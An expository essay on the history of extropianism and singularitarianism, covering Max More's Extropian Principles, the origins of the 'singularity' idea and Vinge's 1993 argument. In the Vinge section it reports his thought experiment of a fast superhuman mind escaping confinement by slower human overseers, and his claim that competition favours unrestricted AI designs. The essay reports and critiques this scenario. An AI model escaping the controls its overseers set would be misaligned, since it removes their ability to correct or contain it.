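# Extropianism and Singularitarianism: Enhanced Intelligence and a Technological Break in History

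## Where the two ideas came from

Extropianism and singularitarianism both belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. The philosopher Max More codified extropianism from the late 1980s as a philosophy of open-ended improvement. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, built it on "extropy", which he defined as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The term is a metaphor that plays on entropy, and no instrument measures it. Singularitarians expect minds greater than human to break the course of history fairly soon, an event they call the singularity. In the stricter sense of the name, they also work to bring it about. Only singularitarianism requires belief in such a turning point, and a singularitarian may take little interest in the rest of the extropian programme.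 The two groups still overlapped heavily. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), the American writer on artificial intelligence who gave singularitarianism its programme, described its intellectual heritage as transhumanism and extropianism.

### Transhumanism before the extropians

The ambition is much older than either movement. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes back to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620. Bacon wanted to use science to master nature and so improve human life, a project he described as "effecting all things possible".

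In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), the British biologist Julian Huxley proposed the name "transhumanism" and argued that the universe had begun to understand itself through human beings. This had in effect made man "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", a post he had not asked for and could not refuse. His task was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. Huxley thought people had scarcely begun to find out what those possibilities were, since most develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity.

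Huxley's essay proposes that people transcend themselves through education, a better social environment, towns that are not ugly, techniques of spiritual development, and a population policy that puts the quality of people before their number. It lacks the machines found in later transhumanist writing. Huxley described the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but then predicted an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and later transhumanists mostly kept the second. More's definition of transhumanism dates from 1990 and appears in a glossary that More (2001) compiled as president of the Extropy Institute, the extropians' organisation. It describes intelligent life evolving beyond its "currently human form" by means of science and technology.

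F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist and futurist, did much to move the idea from Huxley's version towards More's. He changed his name to FM-2030 to mark the year he would turn 100, but he died in 2000. In a glossary, More credits him with the terms "transhuman" and "posthuman". A posthuman is a being with capacities far beyond those of any unaltered human, and a transhuman, as More defined the word, is someone actively preparing to become one. The glossary also includes blunter terms that Esfandiary coined. To "deflesh" is to replace flesh with something else, and to "deanimalize" is to replace our animal organs with durable, pain-free prostheses. He called the opposition "biological fundamentalism".

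In the 1970s Timothy Leary, the American psychologist known for promoting LSD, proposed the formula SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. The formula offers little argument, but its aims closely match those of the extropians of the early 1990s, and More's glossary has terms for all three. Extropolis was a proposed extropian community in orbit or in the asteroid belt. An "extropiate" was any drug that sharpens thinking or lengthens life, and "deathism" meant the attitudes of people who accept or glorify death. Because More doesn't credit Leary with any of these words, the likeness may show only that similar people were reading similar books.

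### Von Neumann's singularity

None of these writers' ideas depended on a singularity. The term has a separate history, which starts with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these trends made it look as though "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, a point past which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

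Ulam's account is a single sentence in his own words, with no date and no argument. Later writers tend to quote it as von Neumann's, but Ulam does not make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity".

It is also not clear that the conversation concerned what singularitarians now have in mind. In his 1993 essay on the coming singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the word popular, wrote that von Neumann appeared to mean ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Ulam's text supports this reading, since the sentence mentions only technology and ways of life. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines there, although elsewhere in the memoir he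 describes how von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of automata and the workings of the nervous system. Von Neumann thus knew the subjects that Vinge's idea draws on, but nothing in this passage shows that he combined them.

In complex analysis, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply growing without limit. If either man meant the term technically, it suggests wild behaviour more than speed. But "essential" may just as well have been ordinary English. Von Neumann's authority as a forecaster does not carry much weight. Ulam reports that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but also that he considered another calamity extremely likely almost immediately afterwards, and was wrong.

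### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

According to *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky's repost of a letter he had sent to a programmers' magazine the year before, the word "singularity" began as a term for a mathematical function going to infinity. Physicists then used it for the centre of a black hole, where their models break down. Vinge borrowed the black hole as an analogy for a future that contains minds greater than ours, which our models of the future could not handle either. Other people then started drawing graphs of technical progress, which brought back the idea of infinity, until any curve that shot up towards infinity at some date could be called a singularity.

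Only certain curves do this, and exponential curves are not among them. A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. If it doubles every ten years, it will be 1,024 times its starting size after a century. The curve has a finite height at every date, and no date on it is special.

Hyperbolic growth is growth in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose that the first doubling again takes ten years, but that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The time needed for all of them together is

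$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots = 20 \text{ years},$$

so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. If the starting size is 1 and $t$ counts the years, the curve is

$$x(t) = \frac{20}{20 - t}.$$

At ten years this gives 2, at fifteen years 4. At twenty years it gives nothing at all, because the formula divides by zero. The two kinds of growth start out together and part quickly:

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Time taken, exponential | Time taken, hyperbolic |
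|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 4 | 20 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 8 | 30 years | 17.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 years | 20 years less about a week |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 years | 20 years less about ten minutes |

The difference comes from the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential when its speed is proportional to the size already reached ($dx/dt = kx$), as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. It follows the hyperbola in the example when its speed is proportional to the square of the size ($dx/dt = kx^2$), as if the interest rate rose in proportion to the balance.

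Yudkowsky's letter gives an example of how such feedback might arise. Computing speeds double every two years, and then artificial intelligences running on those computers take over the research. After their first two-year doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The series sums to four years. He called this speculation half-serious, and the arithmetic depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thought as the last.

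No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula must stop being true by the date at which its value becomes infinite. That date gives no information about what replaces the formula. For example, Yudkowsky noted that a hyperbola fitted world population much better than an exponential did, and that it reached infinity in 2029. He added that this had nothing to do with enhanced intelligence, and that people confused it with Vinge's singularity only because both were graphs about the future with an infinity in them.

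### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky had begun to find the confusion annoying. In a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded as the Singularity Institute, he sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. Separating the claims is the useful part of the scheme, because it is easy to argue for the modest version of an idea and then assume the ambitious one without arguing for it.

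He assigned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but more is coming because technology feeds on itself and change speeds up. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

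Vinge is the only advocate on the list for the event horizon, which is named after the boundary around a black hole. The idea is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so the future will differ in kind from the past once technology improves on those brains, through artificial intelligence or brain-computer interfaces. The strong version is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as clever. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you can know in advance only if you play at its level.

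The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway rise in intelligence. Yudkowsky put himself in this school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong version of the claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out, but if it is 1.1, the process can continue until it reaches a physical limit.

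Yudkowsky's main observation was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, since progress should stop following the old curve once minds as fast as transistors are doing the work. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, though he doesn't spell this out. If the future beyond superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict that intelligence will climb until it reaches the limits of physics.

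He wrote this guide as a party to the dispute, and his own position had changed. In the letter he had insisted that "singularity" really means the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions, which is close to the event horizon idea. In 2007 he still called that the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word, which leaves out Ulam.

The extropians don't fit well into Yudkowsky's three schools. He mentions an old extropian FAQ that defined the singularity as an inflection point, the time when technological development is fastest and about to slow, and he dismisses this as a definition without an argument. That criticism is fair, but an inflection point belongs to an S-shaped curve, and none of his schools includes a slowdown in its definition. More's glossary entry combines two of the schools in the way Yudkowsky objected to. It describes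 a point or short period in which development accelerates enormously (accelerating change), so that "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived" (an event horizon).

### The word "singularitarian"

The extropian Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 as a name for believers in a singularity. His circle enjoyed making up words, and More credits him with another from June of that year, "evoluture", meaning an organism that evolved rather than being created. Yudkowsky quotes an earlier definition of "singularitarian" in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He names no author, but the definition is almost certainly Plus's. It covers anyone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". The definition refers to technological progress, as Ulam had, and does not mention superhuman minds. It requires only that a singularitarian hold this opinion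 and argue for it.

The word spread slowly. At the end of 2001 More still had not added it to his glossary, though he listed it among the obvious omissions. Plus "didn't do much with it", Yudkowsky later said in a statement reproduced in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky then narrowed the meaning to someone who considers it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to do so. Kurzweil, however, later used the word in his own sense, and other people still apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity, which is more or less what Plus had meant.

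## The extropian position: improvement without a fixed end

A singularitarian in Plus's sense expects an event, whereas More asked extropians to keep improving themselves and their societies, with no final state at which they could stop. He called what this improvement increases "extropy". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More credits the word to Tom W. Bell, with whom he began publishing the magazine *Extropy* in 1988.

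In the 1996 text of the Extropian Principles, More still called extropy "a measure" of eight things, among them intelligence, energy, diversity and growth, although he gave no unit and no rule for adding them up. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, dropped the suggestion of a quantity and used extropy as a metaphor for "all that contributes to our flourishing". His last definition changed "order" to "functional order", limited extropy to living or organisational systems, and added a drive to improve. This definition excludes crystals, which are highly ordered, because their order serves no function and they have no drive to improve.

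### The essay of 1990

More set out the philosophy behind the word in "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", published in *Extropy* in the summer of 1990. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* describes the essay as a discussion of religion, agnosticism, atheism and the search for meaning. In More's later summary, transhumanism can do for people some of what a religion does, without a higher power, the supernatural or faith.

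In his preface to the 1996 Principles, More argues that religions have given people meaning and purpose but have also suppressed intelligence and held back progress. He believes people can avoid these harms and still have a purpose if they find it in boundless improvement, pursued through reason and open to correction. Years later he made much the same argument to the journalist Joe Carmichael, saying that transhumanists keep the benefits of religion and leave out the supernatural.

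Secular humanists would accept most of this, but More disagrees with them about means. On his account, humanists try to improve human nature through education and culture alone. He thinks that many of the worst limits are biological, such as ageing, which education cannot stop. He also thinks we owe human nature no loyalty, since he regards it as one point on an evolutionary path. In his 1990 definition of transhumanism, he wanted this evolution to speed up, but only if "life-promoting principles and values" guided it. Faster evolution is therefore not good in itself, and a transhumanist needs some account of what to aim for.

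More came to this view in a similar way. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) describes how he took an interest in psychic phenomena as a boy, then gave them up, along with religion, as he learned more science. That left technology, "steered by human values", as the only way he could see to get past human limits. The argument shows that self-improvement could give a person purpose, but not that the improvements are attainable. More also mostly takes it as obvious that a longer and more intelligent life is better.

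### What the principles ask of a person

The Extropian Principles were his account of what to aim for, and he revised them for more than a decade. The earliest version used here is 2.01, dated August 1992, from a copy on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. Version 2.5 had five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, and Spontaneous Order. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy* records the mnemonic formed by their initials, BEST DO IT SO. Versions 3.0 and 3.11 had the same seven principles, and the summaries became milder over the course of the revisions.

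| | 2.01 (1992) | 2.5 (in use by 1994) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principle | Boundless Expansion | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| To seek beside intelligence and wisdom | personal power | effectiveness | effectiveness | effectiveness |
| Length of life | unlimited | unlimited | indefinite | open-ended |
| Direction of growth | into the universe, to "infinite existence" | into the universe, "advancing without end" | into the universe, "advancing without end" | "in healthy directions without bound" |
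| Principle about society | Spontaneous Order | Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society |

Under the seven final headings, More mostly asks for habits of mind or conduct. Perpetual Progress means being willing to question natural and traditional limits, while keeping what works for as long as it works. Under Self-Transformation, a person applies this attitude to himself. He follows research on ageing, learns better ways of thinking, plans for changes to his brain and body as they become possible, and works on his temper and friendships. He may try to improve other people only by example and argument.

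Practical Optimism means expecting that people can solve their problems and being ready to start. More contrasts it with faith, by which he means confidence that some outside force, whether God, the State or extraterrestrials, will solve them. Intelligent Technology means judging inventions by what they do for people's lives. Rational Thinking means admitting error and accepting no person, book or single principle as the final authority. More supports this with pancritical rationalism, a theory of knowledge that builds on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper. According to this theory, no belief rests on a foundation that is certain, and people improve their beliefs by guessing and then criticising the guesses.

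The other two principles, Open Society and Self-Direction, concern freedom. In an Open Society, people can speak, criticise, experiment and leave. A group may be as strict as it likes, provided its members consented and can quit. Under Self-Direction, each person decides whether and how to change, and bears the consequences. In 1998 More rejected all coercion, even for a person's own good. By 2003 he had narrowed the ban to the coercion of "mature, sound minds" and made an exception for self-protection. The change is sensible, because the earlier wording would have made it hard to stop a child from experimenting on himself.

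The 2003 revision also mostly replaced version 3.0's "Extropians seek" with "extropy means", and More explained that "we" referred to anyone who agreed with what they were reading. Readers could accept or reject each principle separately. He conceded that the document lost some emotional force as a result.

### Bigger or better

Some extropians did not want the milder version. Much of the argument took place on their mailing list, where More asked for comments on his drafts.

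In August 1996, Eric Watt Forste, a subscriber, complained that the word "boundless" seemed to attract the word "optimism", so that opponents could accuse extropians of boundless optimism. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) had already joked that one extropian's name needed "a little more boundless optimism". Forste liked "unlimited progress", but he foresaw that critics would confuse it with the inevitable progress they associated with Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher. The difference matters to More's position, because progress with no known upper limit could still stop if people stopped working at it. More preferred "improvement" and rejected "evolution", agreeing with Forste that the term was value-neutral.

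*Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) is a draft with seven principles. More said he wanted a more sober style without losing all of the original spirit. In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, Elaine Walker (2000) thought the spirit had been lost. She had chanted her favourite principles for years from a 1994 copy, but in the new version "Boundless Expansion" was gone and "Dynamic Optimism" had become "Practical Optimism", which she wrote "is not going to get us into space". Yudkowsky replied by recommending his own Singularitarian Principles, then noticed that they also needed revision.

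Dan Fabulich, who had argued for the word "practical", answered that outsiders had heard "dynamic optimism" as extreme optimism and missed its point, which was a readiness to change strategy to get things done. On expansion, he asked who cared about "bigger" when the aim was to get better. More gave a similar reason, saying that "Boundless Expansion" had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, with "a 'pave over the universe' image".

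Michael Lorrey was unconvinced, pointing out that extropians spent a good deal of time discussing engineering on an astronomical scale and that one of them wanted to take the universe apart atom by atom and rebuild it. He argued that they were universe pavers and ought to be discussing what to pave. His objection had some merit at the time, since the summary in version 3.0 kept the sentence about expanding into the universe word for word under its new heading. More removed that sentence only in 2003, and he still expected life to spread beyond the Earth.

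The new name changed what More had to defend. Anyone can tell whether a civilisation has expanded, but judging whether it has improved requires a standard of better and worse. More takes that standard from the other principles and from the judgement of the person doing the improving.

### From the free market to the open society

The principle about society changed more fundamentally. A spontaneous order, such as a language or a market, grows out of the separate actions of many people without anyone designing it. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) introduced respect for spontaneous order as one limit on how transhumanists should pursue their goals. More argued that they were obliged to consider such limits because the radical changes they wanted in the human condition would require powerful technologies and produce enormous social changes.

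Five years later, in the 1996 text, the principle had become largely an economic doctrine. More identified it with the free market and wrote that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as systems society was evolving away from, towards a network of independent agents coordinated by the market.

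A subscriber named Sarah Marr found a weakness in the concept that summer. More had told her that governments result from a kind of spontaneous order without being examples of it, and that the term would be meaningless unless it was limited to certain processes. Marr asked whether he was then defining spontaneous order by what extropians found desirable. Her objection is a good one, because if states arise from the unplanned actions of many people, as markets do, a preference for unplanned order gives no reason to prefer markets. Defining the term to exclude states only restates a preference that comes from somewhere else.

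A week later More announced that he would drop the principle of spontaneous order. He wrote that he had been considering this for over a year, because few people understood the idea without a theoretical background and because it might suggest that extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership". But the September 1998 draft still contained a section on spontaneous order, and one list member found its affirmation of capitalism much stronger than before. Another comment on the draft objected that extropy was "not simply the libertarian branch of the transhumanist movement". The writer thought well of markets but didn't want to have to stop being an extropian if he ever changed his mind.

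"Self-Ownership" did not last either and became "Self-Direction." More had meant the original term mainly psychologically, as control over one's own life, but he came to agree that "ownership" was primarily a political word.

A proposal from J. Maxwell Legg, another subscriber, to allocate goods without money finally settled the matter. In October 1998 More told him that such a system, if anyone could make it work, would be perfectly compatible with the Principles. More still thought that some form of market was usually the best arrangement, and probably would be for quite a while, but he no longer wanted to make this belief essential. He did want to exclude any central authority that forbade experiments, and gave "Stalinist transhumanism" as an example. Ten days later he posted a near-final text in which Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order.

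This was a real change of position, from a claim about which institution works best to a claim about how people can find out, by trying different arrangements and criticising the results. More also changed his reading list, adding Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1998 and dropping Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea*. But he kept Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for a society without a state, among the ten books to read first, so a newcomer might not have noticed much difference. He also kept the argument that no group of experts can understand and control an economy made up of people like themselves.

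### Intelligence as one good among several

Every version of the first principle puts intelligence first among several goals. The summaries also list wisdom, a longer life and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits. For More, the purposes of technology include expanded intelligence, superior physical abilities, psychological refinement, social advance and indefinite lifespans. The programme aims to improve character as much as intelligence. In More's later description, a posthuman would think far better than we do and would also have more refined emotions, with more joy and less anger, or whatever changes that individual preferred.

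Much of the philosophy depends on this last qualification. Individuals are to raise their own capacities by choice, and they may stop where they like. In 1996 More recommended methods that suit such a person, including drugs that improve thinking, computer networks, meditation, faster ways of learning and, before long, connections between brains and computers. The same text lists artificial intelligence as one of about a dozen technologies that would speed things up. The corresponding 2003 list does not include it by name, though it does include "intelligent agents". More expected people to integrate their cleverest machines into themselves.

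A separate machine more intelligent than everyone would therefore not complete the extropian programme. It might help people live longer and think better, but if it ran their lives, however wisely, they would lose the self-direction that More counts as part of the goal. He did not rank these aims in a way that would let enough intelligence make up for lost freedom.

Max More rejected the idea of a perfect society and coined "extropia" as an alternative to utopia. He used the word for an open framework in which people form whatever institutions they prefer and keep revising them, and he glossed it as "ever-receding stretch goals for society". He complained that critics who accuse transhumanists of longing for perfection confuse continual change with a state in which nothing changes.

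### Three meanings of "singularity"

This kind of philosophy does not need a singularity. In 1996 More mentioned one in passing, as something to which progress was leading "in the eyes of some of us", but the sentence no longer appears in version 3.0. When Kurzweil asked him in 2002 what the word meant, More distinguished three ideas.

The first is a prediction horizon, or "wall", much like the event horizon in Yudkowsky's scheme. Some people date it, often to around 2035. More observed that the idea requires no date because the horizon can move, drawing closer as change speeds up and receding as people advance.

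He named the second after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, artificial intelligence reaches the human level, superintelligence follows immediately, and the machines' runaway acceleration leaves humans behind. Humans have no guaranteed place in this future. In the happier versions, the machines raise humans to their own level by uploading them, which means copying the working structure of their brains into computers.

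More expected only the third, which he called a surge. In a surge, progress keeps accelerating and carries humanity into a posthuman condition within a historically short time, but without any discontinuity. The rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity", so growth can be exponential and need not be hyperbolic. People may be at different stages at the same time, and the changes may come one by one. He thought it fairly likely, for instance, that very long lives would come before superintelligence.

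More and Kurzweil record several reasons for this choice. More granted that a single runaway machine was entirely possible, but he thought superintelligence was more likely to arise from networks of computers and their users, or from ever closer connections between people and machines, with biological enhancement contributing in the early stages. He expected hardware as powerful as a brain by about 2030 but doubted that it would lead immediately to a superhuman mind, which was consistent with his scepticism in 1998 about a fast takeoff. He also thought that technical forecasts left out institutions. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains appeared in the mid-1990s, once firms had reorganised around the machines.

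He did not think any of this made the surge inevitable. Biological warfare might destroy humanity, or people might turn against change. He also worried that belief in a fixed date would encourage hopes of a "Future Rapture". Kurzweil answered that his own trends implied at least a surge in the first half of the century.

The surge is much easier to defend than the other two singularities, partly because it is a weaker claim. More called it a singularity because the transition would be brief by historical standards and because posthuman life would be largely incomprehensible to people as they are now. The first reason would also apply to the industrial revolution, so only the second sets the surge apart. The second reason brings back part of the prediction horizon, though in the moving form that More could accept.

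His dates were also loose. He placed the posthuman singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He hoped he was being too pessimistic, since he would be in his eighties or nineties by then. 2020 has passed without the surge he described, which is consistent with his forecast but hardly confirms it. The range still has more than seventy years to run, so it is of little use to an extropian deciding what to do this decade.

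### Too vague to act on?

The same complaint applies to the Principles. Almost everyone favours progress, reason and intelligent technology, and a reader could agree with all seven headings without learning what to do next.

More replied in the document itself that the Principles specify no "particular beliefs, technologies, or policies". He offered them as values for making sense of new choices, not as a complete philosophy of life. He told the mailing list that he saw them as ["more like attractors than axioms"], points that a network of ideas tends towards.

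Values of this kind do rule some things out. Suppose a man wants to take a new drug to improve his memory. An extropian cannot tell him to refuse it because it is unnatural, or have the state forbid it for his own good. The man cannot take it on faith either. He has to look at the evidence, decide for himself and accept the result. Whether he should take the drug depends on facts that no list of values could contain, and on this point More's reply seems right.

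It works less well where the values conflict. If the drug made people cleverer but also more obedient, Perpetual Progress would count in its favour and Self-Direction against it, and the values have no order of priority. The Principles also help little when one person's experiment endangers everyone else. More later tried to fill this gap with the proactionary principle, his rule for weighing the risks of new technology.

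The Principles also contain some forecasts. More wrote in 2003 that the coming decades "will bring enormous changes" and transform our lives for the better. In his later essay, he conceded that transhumanism depends on expecting, in very general terms, that technology will keep advancing, but he insisted that no specific prediction is essential to it. That is a fair statement of the position, because if ageing proved impossible to slow, the wish for a longer life would be just as reasonable, but an extropian could do much less about it.

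## Vinge's position: superhuman minds and the limit of foresight

Vernor Vinge expected technology to create minds more intelligent than any human within about thirty years, and he doubted that people could foresee much of what would happen afterwards. His position depends on that forecast, unlike Max More's extropian philosophy, which is based on values and which More could still hold if he were wrong about every date.

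### From fiction to forecast

Vinge came to this view through science fiction. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!", his story in the March 1966 issue of *Analog*, is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to the human level. In a talk about the singularity, Vinge (2005) listed it as an early story of intelligence amplification, which means making existing minds more capable instead of building separate machine minds. In January 1983 he wrote a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that predicted people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and already contained his comparison with a black hole. In More and Kurzweil, More credits Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) with making the word "singularity" popular. Its characters were in suspended time during the event and can only guess why everyone else has gone.

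Vinge presented the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that writers of "hard" science fiction had felt the problem first, because they try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once put galactic empires and godlike beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" only a short way ahead. This is better evidence about novels than about the future, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow, and a future without such characters might still be predictable in other ways.

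### The argument of 1993

Vinge named four routes to a superhuman mind. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might wake up together as a single superhuman mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since one success would be enough. But he pointed out that the first three need better computer hardware. In comments written in 2003 and included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. The routes are therefore not independent, because a stall in hardware would hold back all four.

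Vinge expected rapid change afterwards, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the world has to serve as the test. Humans can simulate possible outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. The new minds could then create still more intelligent ones in even less time. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

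The analogy makes a large speed-up plausible, but it rests on a single earlier transition and gives no way to calculate how large or sudden the next one would be. Max More and the economist Robin Hanson both disputed the speed.

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, competition will bring it about, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that anyone who forbids it merely lets someone else get it first. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but it works against an agreement that all the main competitors could verify only if that agreement would break down, which Vinge assumed without much argument.

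In 1998 Yudkowsky described the singularity as both good and practically inevitable. Vinge replied that he wanted to say yes, but that the belief that something is both good and inevitable had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He added that such beliefs are sometimes true.

Even if the event was inevitable, Vinge wrote, people could still set its initial conditions, just as small things trigger the largest avalanches. In his 2003 comments, he said the value of planning depended on how long the transition took. He called a transition of a few hundred hours a "hard takeoff" and one of decades or more a "soft takeoff". Planners could experiment and correct their mistakes during a soft takeoff, but he saw little they could do about a hard one.

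### Faster minds and greater minds

Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, argued that people could confine superhuman devices and examine their results safely. In reply, Vinge imagined a person locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time.

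At that ratio, one of your years lasts about 32 seconds for them, and three of their weeks give you more than 57,000 years. Vinge called a mind with human abilities but much greater speed "weak superhumanity". You have plenty of time to plan, but whether any plan can work depends on the locks and on what you can learn through the data link, and extra speed does not determine either.

"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-like mind running faster. Vinge could not say exactly what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. A better kind of mind might likewise have thoughts that ours could never reach, even with unlimited time. He believed that many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak version, a faster human-like mind,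 and that thinking about the strong one would give better guesses about the world after the singularity.

Vinge's dog example is a good reminder that speed of thought differs from quality of thought. Max More later used it to question whether strong superhumanity would follow quickly from the weak kind. But the example may make weak superhumanity seem less important than it would be, because dogs do not write down what they learn, whereas a thousand years of human thinking has added up to a great deal.

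Vinge also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to control the machine would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted version, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design. This assumes that making a machine safer always makes it less able, and he gave no example.

Vinge thought the results could be very bad. Humanity might die out, although he suggested that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human power, and he imagined some of them doing nothing but signal processing. Even the best outcome troubled him. He argued that a mind with a fixed capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. To go on living it must grow, and once it has grown enough, it may have little fellow feeling with the person it used to be.

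### Signs that no singularity is coming

Vinge also tried to imagine how the world would look if he was wrong. He allowed that the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right in their arguments against thinking machines, and that the brain might be far more powerful than most researchers believed. At an August 1992 workshop he described, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

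In any of these cases, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which is that engineers might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed the worry as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If $H$ is the power of the hardware, $E$ the effectiveness of the software and $c$ a constant, then

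$$E = c \log_2 H.$$

Each doubling of $H$ adds the same amount $c$ to $E$. Hardware a thousand times as powerful therefore adds about $10c$, and the next $10c$ requires another factor of a thousand. Exponential progress in chips would give only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge had already proposed the law in 1998, when he stressed that he was not claiming it was true and that he had not said how to measure software's effectiveness.

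Vinge did name signs that people could watch for. In his 2005 talk, the signs against a singularity were the failure of large software projects, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research. The signs in favor included lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors. In 1998 he had given most weight to how people build very large systems. If they kept treating this work as deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, and people began to describe the most powerful systems in animal terms, he thought a singularity was probably on its way.

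### The claim about 2005 and 2030

Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer, had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. To avoid setting a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 he still considered this range reasonable.

As of October 2026, the claim is still open. The event did not occur before 2005, and the period has a little over four years left. Computers now outperform people at many separate tasks, but Vinge meant a greater-than-human intelligence that takes over from people in driving progress, and people still direct the research. Vinge set a tighter deadline in the abstract of the 1993 essay, where he predicted that humanity would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty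 years, by 2023. Nobody had created such an intelligence by then, although someone could argue that the means, at least in hardware, already existed.
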